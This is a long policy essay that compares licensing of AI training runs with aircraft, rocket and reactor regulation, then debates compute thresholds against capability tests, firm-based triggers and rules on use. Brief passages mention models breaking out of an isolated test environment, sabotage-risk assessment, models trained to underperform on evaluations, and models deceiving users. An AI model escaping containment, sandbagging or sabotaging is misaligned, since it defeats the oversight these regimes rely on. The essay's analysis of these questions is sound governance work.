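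Complex software has too many possible states to test them all, so the FAA accepts "development assurance", which is evidence that engineers wrote down every requirement, checked that none was missing and verified that the design met them all. The worse the consequences of a malfunction, the more rigorous this work must be. Nobody can test a trained AI model exhaustively either. But engineers cannot trace the trillion parameters set by a training run back to requirements, as they can with a flight computer's code.

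### The accident record and the 737 MAX

Flying has become far safer under this system. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of dying on a commercial flight had fallen 39-fold, from about 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Also in 2024, Salvador counted two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. In January 2025, 67 people died when an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington.

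Certification is only part of the reason flying became safer. Over the same decades, airlines bought more reliable engines, trained crews differently and installed equipment that warns pilots of high ground. Investigators also studied every major crash, and regulators turned the findings into new requirements. An AI regulator that copied the certificates without the investigations would leave out much of what made aviation safer.

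The worst recent failure of certification was the approval of the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. It relied on one sensor at a time, and in both crashes that sensor gave false readings. The rule against catastrophic single failures should have excluded such a design, but Boeing had put the failure in a less severe category because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within about four seconds. A congressional investigation later found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, and had considered the result catastrophic.

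Boeing's own employees did much of the checking. The FAA authorises employees of large manufacturers to examine designs and approve results on its behalf, because the manufacturers have far more engineers. About 1,500 people did this work at Boeing, overseen by an FAA office with a few dozen staff. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

Congress tightened the rules on delegation in 2020 but kept the practice. It also told the FAA to make applicants document how their systems can fail and how quickly pilots would respond, and the FAA rewrote its guidance accordingly. The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, then returned part of that authority in September 2025.

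An AI authority would be under even more pressure to delegate, because it would have fewer experts, and developers would know their own models best. The MCAS case suggests it should at least classify dangers itself. If a developer is allowed to decide that a model's misbehaviour is minor because staff will notice it in time, the strictest tests may never apply.

### What a launch licence permits

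American companies need an FAA licence to launch a rocket. FAA's *Streamlined Launch and Reentry License Requirements* brought several types of operation under a single set of rules, which set limits on risk and give the operator some freedom in how to meet them. According to eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, the operator may begin the flight only if all risks to the public are within those limits. The main measure is the expected number of casualties:

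E = p₁ × n₁ + p₂ × n₂ + …

Each p is the probability of a particular accident, and each n is the average number of people outside the operation it would kill or seriously injure. The website PolicyRisk gives the limit as 1 in 10,000 per launch. An older version of the rule, which LegalFix reproduces, has the same limit and counts falling debris, toxic gas and blast.

Suppose a new rocket has a 20% chance of exploding, but its path crosses so little inhabited land that an explosion would cause 0.0002 casualties on average. The expected number of casualties from the launch is 0.00004, less than half the limit. The FAA can license the launch despite the high chance of failure because the company has chosen a path where an explosion would be very unlikely to hurt anyone.

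Many rockets also need a way to end a flight that goes wrong. The FAA defines a flight safety system as one that limits the danger by ending the flight in a controlled way, either by destroying the vehicle or by a gentler method such as shutting off its engines. These systems don't always work as well as intended. When SpaceX's Starship lost control on its first full test in April 2023, it took about 40 seconds to break up after the destruct command. Nobody was hurt, but the FAA required 63 corrective actions before Starship could fly again.

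The company must also insure against claims from the public. The FAA calculates a "maximum probable loss", which claims should have no more than about a 1 in 10 million chance of exceeding. PolicyRisk puts the typical requirement at $100 million to $500 million. The federal government may pay claims above the required insurance, up to a further limit, if Congress provides the money.

Insurance is the hardest part of the launch licence to copy for AI. The FAA can use the rocket's weight, its fuel and a map of the population to estimate an amount that claims would almost never exceed. Losses from a training run could range from nothing to those of a pandemic, and nobody has a defensible way to choose the equivalent amount. A regulator could still require insurance for a fixed sum, which would compensate victims of smaller accidents but should not be treated as a measurement of the risk.

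### How a reactor gets permission

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) traditionally makes two decisions about each reactor. A company first applies for a construction permit with a preliminary safety analysis, and may leave some technical questions for later. When the plant is nearly complete, the company submits a final analysis and applies for an operating licence.

The weakness of this procedure is that the second decision comes after the company has spent most of the money. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion. Local authorities refused to help plan an evacuation, and by the time the NRC granted a full licence in 1989, the owner had agreed to close the plant, which never operated commercially.

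The NRC introduced the combined licence that same year. It lets a company that uses an approved design get permission to build and operate in one decision. Before loading fuel, the company must show that the finished plant passes the inspections and tests listed in the licence.

To support an application, engineers carry out a probabilistic risk assessment. They start with something that might go wrong and follow the possible consequences step by step. If a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, and all its backup generators fail to start one time in 1,000, it will lose both about once in 20,000 years. If the remaining cooling then fails one time in ten, the core will overheat about once in 200,000 years by this route. The engineers add up the frequencies of thousands of such sequences. The NRC's guideline for core damage is about one in 10,000 per year of operation.

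The estimates are less reliable than they look. As with the three flight computers, multiplying the failure probabilities works only if the failures are independent. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami flooded most of the backup generators, and three reactors suffered severe core damage. Worldwide, power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years and at least five, including those three, have suffered such damage, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. Comparing that rate with the guideline is crude, because many of the reactors were older than the guideline or outside the NRC's jurisdiction.

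American reactors are slow and expensive to license and build. Southern Company applied for a combined licence for two reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, in 2008 and received it in 2012. The second reactor entered service in 2024, about seven years late. The project cost around $35 billion, compared with an original estimate of $14 billion. NuScale spent more than $500 million developing its small-reactor design and getting it certified. That is more than three times the roughly $140 million it costs to rent H100s for a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

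The NRC, which critics blame for the high cost of nuclear plants, took four years to license Vogtle, and construction took another twelve. The design was new to American builders, and its supplier, Westinghouse, went bankrupt during the work. Licensing can also add to construction costs, since a builder may need approval to change the design. Even so, the Vogtle timeline does not show that faster licensing alone would have made the plant cheap.

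Congress and the White House have tried to speed up the NRC. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 cut fees for applicants with advanced designs and told the commission to regulate without unnecessarily limiting nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to overhaul its regulations. The NRC's staff finished their safety evaluation of TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming in December 2025, about 21 months after the company applied for a construction permit. TerraPower still needs a separate operating licence.

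For AI, even an 18-month deadline would be too long. A large training run lasts a few months, and a developer that waited a year and a half would begin with outdated chips and methods. Mark and Scher consider approval sound in principle but warn that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow. They add that American courts may treat a developer's algorithms, though probably not its models' parameters, as protected speech, a legal problem that reactor builders do not have. They expect an approval scheme to survive a free-speech challenge if Congress authorises it and developers have proper procedural safeguards.

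### Which regime fits a training run

The table matches the decisions in each industry with the nearest decision about a model.

| Decision | Aircraft | Rocket | Reactor | Training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the design | Type certificate | Safety review within the launch licence | Design certification, or review within the application | Review of the model's design, data and expected capabilities |
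| Permit building | Production certificate, for copies | No separate licence | Construction permit | Approval of the data centre and its security |
| Permit the start | Experimental certificate, for test flights | Launch licence | Permission to load fuel | Permission to begin the run |
| Permit operation | Airworthiness certificate for each aircraft | Launch licence, until the flight ends | Operating licence | Permission to use the model internally or release it |

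Salvador's proposal supplies most of the last column. Any developer planning a run above 10^26 FLOP would apply for a "training authorization". The application would describe the model, the schedule and the safety measures, and name data centres certified to withstand attackers of a given strength. The developer would also predict the model's performance at several checkpoints. During the run, officials and the developer would agree on the tests the model had to pass before deployment. A board of officials and independent experts would decide at each stage, and could pause the run.

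This plan borrows more from aircraft certification than the comparison supports. The type certificate works because the FAA knows in advance what a safe aircraft must do. The production certificate exists because a factory can build a good design badly, whereas every copy of a model is identical. The closest aviation equivalent to a training run is the first flight of a prototype, which the FAA allows under a much simpler permit because few people are at risk.

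A launch licence is a better model for permission to start training. It authorises a single risky act before anyone knows how it will end. It protects outsiders by requiring any failure to be contained, so officials do not need proof that failure is unlikely. An AI authority could likewise let a developer train a model of unknown capability if the parameters were well guarded, the model had no internet connection, and someone outside the project team could stop the run. Mark and Scher draw a similar lesson from reactors, whose builders must include features to prevent accidents. They suggest isolation from outside networks and protection against theft as the equivalents for AI.

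Officials can inspect containment before any model exists, but developers have recently failed at it. A rocket launch operator with a comparable record would have trouble getting its next licence. In 2026, OpenAI models that were supposed to be isolated broke out of a test environment and compromised Hugging Face. Security against theft was also weak when Belfield surveyed it in 2024. No company reached the third of five levels on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND. Security at that level would probably stop criminal groups and insiders, but not a leading state's intelligence service.

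The comparison with rockets no longer holds once training ends. A rocket's flight is over within hours or days, but a trained model remains as dangerous as it was on its last day of training, and anyone who steals it can copy it. A licence to start training therefore needs to be followed by a second decision about the finished model. The NRC's older two-step procedure for nuclear plants works this way. A construction permit lets the builder start on preliminary evidence, and an operating licence depends on evidence about the finished plant. The NRC's combined licence would suit AI badly, because it requires engineers to understand how the design will behave before building starts.

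If training and release needed separate approvals, an AI developer might spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model it could never release, a risk like the one that ruined Shoreham. But the developer could keep the parameters, try further safety training and apply again, while Shoreham's owner had no other use for its reactor. Officials could reduce the risk by specifying the tests before the run begins, whereas under Salvador's plan they would settle them only during training.

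Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that licensing in other high-risk industries resembles a licence to deploy a model more than a licence to develop one. They still see a case for development licences, partly because a model could be stolen. They would require licences only for activities that might cause large-scale harm and that other rules could not control.

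### Chips, centrifuges and uranium

Nuclear regulation also has an international side, which covers the material rather than the reactor. In an appendix, Sastry and colleagues compare computing power with uranium. Miners dig up ore and process it into yellowcake, a concentrate that centrifuges enrich to the low level that power stations use or the high level that bombs need. Sastry and colleagues liken chip fabrication to mining, and training to enrichment. Each produces something with peaceful and harmful uses, takes a great deal of money and time, and leaves a trail that inspectors might follow.

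Chips process data, as a footnote in the appendix acknowledges, so a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium. A data centre is like an enrichment plant, and the finished model is like the enriched uranium.

Sastry and colleagues find the nuclear comparison encouraging. Governments have kept track of nuclear material for decades with serial numbers, export controls, inspections and remote monitoring. They have not stopped every country from building nuclear weapons, as North Korea shows, but nobody has committed an act of nuclear terrorism. Chips should be easier to control in one respect, because some steps in chipmaking have only one manufacturer, while the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control have between 6 and 59 each.

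The appendix is equally clear about where the comparison fails:

- Enriched uranium has a narrow range of uses, so inspectors can infer a good deal from its presence. A capable model has many.
- Uranium is radioactive. Border guards can detect it, and inspectors can check a declaration against the radiation they measure. A crate of chips gives off nothing.
- The plans for a bomb are of little use without the material. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, somebody with moderate expertise can use the model without the computing power that went into training it.
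- Countries built the nuclear system piecemeal, over decades and often after a crisis, and they still argue about it.

The third failure matters most for licensing, and the method of nuclear accounting shows why. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses a unit called the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which somebody might be able to make a bomb. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. At each plant, inspectors work out how much material is unaccounted for:

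Missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Even for plutonium, the method has limits. In a plant that handles 8 tonnes a year, a 1% measurement error is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, so the IAEA also relies on cameras and seals. The same method would work for chips, which inspectors can count one by one. It cannot work for models, because a thief who copies a set of parameters leaves the original in place and nothing is missing from the inventory.

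There is no significant quantity for AI either. The 8 kilograms of plutonium reflect the physics of a nuclear chain reaction, which has not changed since 1945. Nuclear analysts also estimate a country's "breakout time", the minimum it needs to enrich enough uranium for one weapon. An AI authority could make a similar calculation. For example, 100,000 H100s would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. But no experiment has shown that a model becomes dangerous at 10^26, and developers keep getting more capability from the same number of operations. The calculation therefore gives the time needed to reach a legal threshold, which may be very different from the time needed to train a dangerous model.

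### What could stand in for failure data

Regulators of aircraft, rockets and reactors all multiply measured failure rates, and the physics behind those rates doesn't change from year to year. An AI regulator has no such rates. Three safeguards that each miss one dangerous request in 1,000 would together miss one in a billion only if they failed independently, and a person trying to misuse a model will search for wording that defeats all three. The FAA applies its one-in-a-billion figure only to hazards it can treat statistically, which do not include deliberate misuse.

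The main alternative is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain's nuclear industry first used safety cases formally in 1965, and they have since spread to car software, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram, estimate how confident they are in it, and update it throughout the system's life.

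For a training run, the overall claim might be that nobody outside the company will suffer serious harm before the release decision. Smaller claims would support it, for example that no employee acting alone can copy the parameters, that the model cannot reach an outside network, and that staff would notice dangerous capabilities within a day. Each claim needs evidence, such as the results of a simulated break-in. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes proposals that go further and borrow the nuclear principle of "affirmative safety", under which developers must show that they keep certain risks below fixed thresholds. To show that, developers must estimate the risk, and they again face the problem of missing data.

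Mark and Scher want developers to make the safety case for release before development starts. That seems too early, since officials would be judging a model nobody has tested. At that stage, developers would find it easier to support a case for starting the run, based on containment, and they could make the case for release later.

Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the safety case, completed the year before, had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed that an aircraft with a long service record must be safe, and an independent adviser had approved their work. An AI developer that expects its model to be harmless could make the same mistake. A regulator should therefore assign someone to try to refute the safety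 case.

Hazard analysis offers some protection against missing a danger. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies a method from systems engineering in which analysts look for ways that control over a system could break down, including when every component works as intended. Because the method doesn't use failure rates, engineers can apply it to a new technology, but the resulting list of dangers doesn't include how likely each one is.

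Salvador's checkpoint predictions would test whether a developer understands its own model. If the results fell outside the predicted range, the developer would have to revise its later predictions and perhaps strengthen its security. If the model matched the best in the world a third of the way through training, officials could stop the run. Developers would have reason to predict honestly, because overestimating the model's abilities would commit them to expensive security and underestimating them could lead to a pause. They could still protect themselves by predicting a very wide range, so officials would need to limit its width.

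By 2026 developers had produced some evidence of this kind, mostly about finished models. In October 2025 Anthropic published a trial report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR, the non-profit evaluator, reviewed the report and broadly agreed, but criticised parts of the reasoning. This was close to a safety case with an independent check, except that Anthropic chose the reviewer and METR had no power to stop anything.

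The law has moved in the same direction. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, developers that sign up must explain to the Commission before release why they consider the risks acceptable, and in many cases must use outside evaluators. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far outsiders took part in their assessments, but does not require an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes rigorous third-party assessment of safety and security at the leading companies. Auditors could check a training licence's requirements for access controls and network isolation, which are familiar subjects in computer security, but they have much less experience of judging what a half-trained model will be able to do.

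Regulators may eventually get failure data from the incident reports that the EU and California already require from AI developers, just as aviation authorities collect reports of near misses as well as crashes. A regulator could turn events like the 2026 break-ins into licence conditions, as the FAA did with Starship's 63 corrections. But much of what we know about aviation safety came from fatal accidents. Mark and Scher recall that the FAA itself grew out of the public reaction to a 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon. Supporters of training licences want AI regulators to be ready before a comparable disaster.

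## The case against regulating AI by computing power

Regulators have no failure rates from which to calculate how dangerous an AI model is, so lawmakers have used the size of its training run instead. Sceptics think this is a poor substitute at any threshold, because it covers harmless large models, misses dangerous small ones, and takes no account of how people use either. They would rather base regulation on what a model can do in tests, the company that builds it, or the way people use it.

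### From compute to harm in three steps

More training compute usually lowers a model's error at predicting text. Lower error usually brings more capability, and a more capable model can usually do more harm. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, describe the same steps and concede that each holds only loosely. On a few tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones.

Small losses at each step add up. Suppose each link has a correlation of 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match, and the errors at one step are unrelated to those at the next. The correlation between compute and harm is then:

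0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

The 0.8 is only an illustration, and the last link, to harm, is probably the weakest. Harm depends on how many people want to misuse a model, how able they are, and how well others can defend themselves, so two countries could face quite different risks from the same model. A model that finds flaws in software, for example, helps both the attacker who exploits them and the engineer who repairs them.

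### Hooker's argument

In the best-known critique, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) concludes that existing thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She objects that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP over some other number. Larger models do produce more toxic text and memorise more private data, but these effects appear far below either threshold. The thresholds therefore rest on a belief that new dangers will appear at larger scales, and she doubts that anyone can predict where. Scaling laws predict most specific skills poorly, although code generation has been fairly predictable. Researchers often have fewer than 100 data points for fitting these laws, because each point is a whole trained model.

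Hooker also shows that small models often beat large ones. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. But training compute also depends on the amount of data. Falcon's developers trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens and Meta used about 15 trillion, so the formula 6 × parameters × tokens gives about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon and 7.2 × 10^23 for Llama. Falcon had 22 times as many parameters but took only about five times as much compute. The example still supports Hooker's argument, but less strongly than the parameter counts suggest. Her wider comparison of models on a public leaderboard also sorts them by parameters rather than compute.

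Her other objections do not depend on the leaderboard. If two developers train identical models and only one adds safety training, the FLOP counts are practically the same, but one model is much safer. A single model's count is also a poor guide to the risk from a product that passes work between several models, searches the internet and runs other software. Such a product may be dangerous even if each part is weak. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which takes up Hooker's critique, adds the problem of distillation, which means training a small model on the answers of a large one. The small model can inherit much of the large one's ability while staying below the threshold.

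Hooker then headed Cohere For AI, the research arm of the developer Cohere, which made some of the small models she praises. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper based on her essay, warns that thresholds could divert safety staff from risks that already exist. Cohere had a commercial interest in the argument, much as OpenAI had in the case for governing compute, but readers can check most of Hooker's evidence.

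### Biology as the hard case

Biden's revoked executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as gene and protein sequences. Hooker points out that one protein model, xTrimoPGLM, had already exceeded it sixfold without seeming any more dangerous than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid this threshold by keeping biological data to just under half of the training data, so that the model fell under the general threshold, which was a thousand times higher.

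A lower threshold covers many more developers. If a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million in rented H100s, one of 10^23 costs about $140,000, which many university laboratories could afford. Heim and Koessler are themselves unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense for specialised biological tools. These tools need roughly a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, data quality matters more for them, and researchers have not established their scaling laws.

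Hooker would replace fixed thresholds with a relative one. Regulators would combine several measures, including tests for the risks they care about, into an index and examine the top 5–10% of models each year, perhaps ranking biological models separately. The EU similarly defines its poverty line as 60% of median income. A percentile guarantees that regulators have some models to examine, but a developer cannot know before training where its model will rank among that year's releases. The number of models examined would also depend on how many trivial ones people publish. The top 5% of 1,000 models is 50, while the top 5% of 10,000 is 500.

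### The "LLM mirage"

Hooker mostly criticises thresholds for training runs. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, extend the attack to export controls on chips. Their "mirage" is the belief that the danger of an AI system depends mainly on the computing power used to build it, so that restricting this power is enough to prevent misuse. (An LLM is a large language model.)

They first argue that many military systems need very little compute. Ukraine's armed forces use models with millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on Nvidia Jetson Orin processors about one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200. Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, is meant for training software to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Outside the military, researchers have shown that AI built for drug discovery can generate thousands of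 potentially lethal compounds. None of these systems would come near a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

The military examples are strong evidence against the claim that chip controls keep AI weapons from an enemy, but weaker evidence against controls on general-purpose models, since a drone's targeting system cannot help a novice design a pathogen. The chemical example is less clear, because somebody with a list of toxic molecules still has to make one. Gupta and Reddie also cite DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model whose developer used chips that complied with export controls. But those chips, Nvidia's H800s, had essentially the H100's processing speed, and the October 2023 rule later covered them. This suggests that the original limit was in the wrong place, not that DeepSeek could do without powerful chips.

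Their second argument is political. The US government never defined the "weaponisation" it wanted to prevent, so nobody had to show that a change in the controls was safe. When the Commerce Department announced the end of the Diffusion Rule, it cited burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy. Months later the administration approved H200 sales to China. Gupta and Reddie argue that a security rule had turned into a negotiation about industrial advantage.

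One proposal is to define weaponisation by intent and effect. An AI system would qualify, regardless of how much compute it used, if somebody deliberately used it to cause harm or gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict, or if it could be used that way with little modification. This would cover a model used in armed drones and exclude a large model with no credible harmful use. However, it could also cover military logistics software that could plausibly change the outcome of a war. Officials would have to judge such software case by case, and an administration that wanted to approve a sale could argue over that judgement as easily as over a chip limit.

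### Duties triggered by test results

The most direct alternative is to test models and impose duties on those that show dangerous abilities. An authority would first list the abilities, then specify the task, the scoring, the tools available to the model and the hardware it runs on. In a cyber test, the model might have to break into deliberately flawed software in an isolated environment, and testers would record how often it succeeded and how long it took. A chemical test would check whether the model could propose a workable route for making a toxic substance. Gupta and Reddie criticise the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark because it mainly measures what a model knows, which may be very different from what it can help someone do.

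Under the plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, would design the tests, and a secure national research cluster would run them. Chipmakers would have to lend new hardware for testing before they could get an export licence. If researchers found that a cluster of mid-range chips could discover software flaws automatically, the Commerce Department would have to adjust its limits accordingly. The plan would keep compute thresholds but use test results to set them.

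It is much easier to show that a model can do something than that it cannot. If a model fails a task in all 300 independent attempts, testers can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 1%. If the true rate is 0.5%, someone who tries 1,000 times has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Results also change with the wording of the request, and a developer might choose easy tests or train the model to underperform on them. Heim and Koessler made these criticisms in 2024, about a year after the first paper on testing for dangerous capabilities. Evaluators have gained experience since, but they still cannot prove that a model lacks an ability, however many attempts fail.

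A trigger based on test results also gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous properties. If a law applies only once somebody has found one, a developer can avoid the law by not investigating, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Regulators currently get much of their information from developers' own research, so such a law could leave them worse informed. Compulsory tests would solve this problem, but the law would then need another way to decide which developers must run them.

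### Duties on large developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base regulation on the company. In their sample text, a "covered frontier developer" is anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The threshold could instead count only spending on compute. They estimate that five to ten American firms develop frontier systems.

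Some critics of model-based rules compare AI companies with banks rather than drug manufacturers. A drug does not usually become more dangerous after it ships, so regulators can approve it as a product. A bank's failures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself. An AI developer might similarly fail by letting a foreign state steal a valuable training method, or by not noticing that an employee is sabotaging its internal systems. A rule about the properties of individual models would not cover either failure. It could also miss a danger that arises when a developer combines two models, such as a skilled autonomous agent with no dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model that has some.

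Critics of compute thresholds point to o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in September 2024. It beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, yet was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. A trigger based on OpenAI's total spending would have covered it. Critics also ask whether a model trained below the threshold should be regulated if its developer used a regulated model to discover its design. Legislators could decide either way, but they would have to anticipate the question.

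A company could also dispute which of its projects fall under the firm-based trigger, because the sample text covers research meant to produce abilities "comparable to or surpassing" typical human cognition. The $1 billion limit would pay for about seven training runs of 10^26 FLOP at $140 million each. Established developers also spend heavily on staff and experiments, but a small new team that copied published methods could complete one or two such runs and stay well below the limit.

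### Rules on use and liability

A third approach is to regulate the people and companies that use AI. The EU, for instance, sets requirements for AI systems of any size that screen job applicants or decide school admissions. Such rules address bias and unfair treatment directly, while a compute threshold would miss most of the systems responsible.

Broad rules on use can affect far more people than a rule on training. Ball and Ramakrishnan examine HB 1709, a bill that Texas lawmakers considered until March 2025. The bill would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI decisions that could materially affect access to jobs, loans and other services. A company that advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to assess the platform's algorithm, which determines who sees the advertisement. Rules on use are also a poor defence against a model that deceives its users, because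 users can seldom detect a flaw that arose in training.

Liability applies after harm has occurred. The victim typically has to show that the developer or user failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Officials don't have to predict which models are dangerous, and the prospect of paying damages encourages caution. But supporters of licensing point out that no developer could pay for a catastrophe. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that judges and regulators could still treat training compute as evidence of risk under existing law, even if no statute mentions it.

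### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what thresholds are for. They call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and say it should serve as an easy first filter for picking out the few models that deserve closer study, not determine which safeguards a model needs. Developers would then test those models, and the next steps would depend on the results.

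Compute suits regulatory thresholds because a developer can estimate it before training at almost no cost, and a cloud provider can roughly check the estimate without seeing the model. Cutting compute to avoid scrutiny usually produces a weaker model, while a developer may be able to manipulate a test score without losing anything. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* objects that thresholds give developers another reason to find more efficient methods, which would let them stay below the limit without losing capability. Toner and Fist, who held workshops on regulating frontier AI, draw a comparison with American banking, where banks must report transactions above $10,000 and some customers therefore split large payments into smaller ones.

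Other regulators use crude filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it orders a full study of the ecological risk. The EU imposes extra duties on online platforms with 45 million or more monthly users, although a platform that size may be harmless.

A filter saves money on evaluations but can miss dangerous models. Suppose developers release 1,000 general-purpose models in a year, ten of them dangerous, and a thorough evaluation of each model costs $1 million.

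| | Models tested | Cost | Dangerous models found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every model | 1,000 | $1 billion | 10 |
| Filter, if danger mostly follows compute | 50 | $50 million | 9 |
| Filter, if it often does not | 50 | $50 million | 5 |

The table assumes that the evaluations never fail. Under its assumptions, the filter is worth using if nine of the ten dangerous models are above the threshold, but hard to defend if five are below it and any one of them could cause a disaster. Nobody knows the real proportion. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, argues that new dangers will probably appear first in the models with the most training compute, because the best language models had consistently come from the largest training runs.

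The first-filter defence therefore works much better against the sceptics' complaint about harmless large models than against their complaint about dangerous small ones. The developer of a harmless large model has to do some paperwork and testing, after which the model can be exempt. EU law already lets a developer argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding 10^25 FLOP. A dangerous small model falls below the compute threshold, so it never reaches the second stage.

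The EU partly addresses this problem by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold, taking into account their capabilities, training data and number of users. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, doubts that this will help much. Officials have too few staff to examine every model, so he expects them to rely on the compute figure more than the law's wording suggests. Toner and Fist suggest combining a high compute threshold with other criteria, such as test scores or a large number of users, to bring in additional models. A cheap automated test for smaller models could serve the same purpose, though it would miss abilities that only a thorough evaluation can reveal.

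### How the alternatives rate on the four properties

Concentration, excludability, quantifiability and detectability also apply to whatever triggers a legal duty. In that case, concentration means how few actors the rule has to cover, and excludability means how far an authority can stop those actors.

| Property | Training compute | Test results | Research spending | Use or harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
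| Concentration | High at 10^26 FLOP | Low: small developers may have dangerous models | High at $1 billion a year | Low: millions of users |
| Excludability | Medium | Medium before release, low once copies exist | Medium: depends on jurisdiction | Low for a determined user with a copy |
| Quantifiability | High for the developer, medium for the authority | Low to medium: scores depend on the method | Medium: accounts exist, but definitions vary | Low before harm, medium after |
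| Detectability | Low without a provider or an insider | Low until somebody runs the test | High for large firms, low for newcomers and states | Medium: harm may be visible before its cause is |

The alternatives also differ in when a regulator can use them. A capability test needs a finished or partly trained model, so a regulator cannot use it to decide who should secure their systems before training begins. Figures for research spending are available earlier, and the regulator can identify an established developer from its accounts. But a foreign military laboratory publishes no accounts and would ignore an American statute. Ukraine and China, for example, can build targeting models without submitting them for testing. Small military models are the sceptics' best examples, but the sceptics' own proposals therefore also have difficulty covering them.

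A compute threshold does no better against a foreign government that refuses to report. A chip control can at least restrict what that government buys, which none of the three alternatives can do alone, but this achieves little if the weapon runs on a cheap processor.

### Agreement on testing, disagreement on whom to test

Both sides accept that a FLOP count does not measure danger. Hooker would keep compute as one part of her index, and Gupta and Reddie say they do not consider it irrelevant. On the other side, Heim and Koessler think most AI rules, including those on bias, copyright and liability, should not depend on compute at all. Both sides also want officials to give test results more weight than the size of a training run when deciding on safeguards.

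Some of the stricter proposals are incompatible with this common ground. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI (2024)* supports compute thresholds as a filter but warns against using them to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. The Sanders–Casar bill would use one that way during its pause, whatever a system's test results. A licence that is triggered by a compute threshold but granted on the basis of security and testing is compatible with the defence of compute as a first filter.

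Supporters and critics of compute thresholds still disagree about how to choose which models to test. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) prefers compute as the main trigger because evaluations cannot cover every risk, including those nobody has thought of. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a trigger based on the developer, because large developers are easier to identify than risky models and change less often. The better choice depends on where dangerous models will come from. If they come from a few rich companies, either trigger will catch most of them, and the developer-based one will also cover those companies' small models. If a newcomer can build a dangerous model with a single large training run, a compute threshold is more likely to catch it. Both triggers will miss a specialised biological model that cost $140,000.

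The dispute over chips is harder to settle, because the first-filter defence does not apply to export controls, which withhold hardware before there is any model to test. Supporters of these controls can say that they aim to limit how much computing power a rival has, and so are not using compute as a proxy for the danger of a particular model. Gupta and Reddie reply that a rival needs only enough capability to exploit weaknesses in American forces, and can get it from small systems. To answer them, supporters would have to show that large general-purpose models give a military rival something that small ones cannot.

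## How each control weakens over time and as it is tightened

A limit written in chips or FLOP restricts less each year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. This would be true even if, as defenders of compute thresholds argue, dangerous abilities appear first in models trained with enormous amounts of computing power. A government can tighten the limit, but a large cut in computing power sets a developer back by less than its size suggests, and each further cut is harder to enforce. Returns can also diminish when a government adds a second or third control to one that already works.

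### How rising efficiency erodes a fixed limit

Let C be the number of FLOP a developer needs today to train a model with a particular ability, and g the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. After t years, the developer needs only:

C / g^t

If g is 3, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and 1.1 × 10^25 in two. The same formula gives the time until the ability comes within reach of a developer who can afford only B FLOP:

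t = log(C / B) ÷ log(g)

Take a company with 1,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, in 180 days they perform:

1,000 × 15,552,000 seconds × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.4 ≈ 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP

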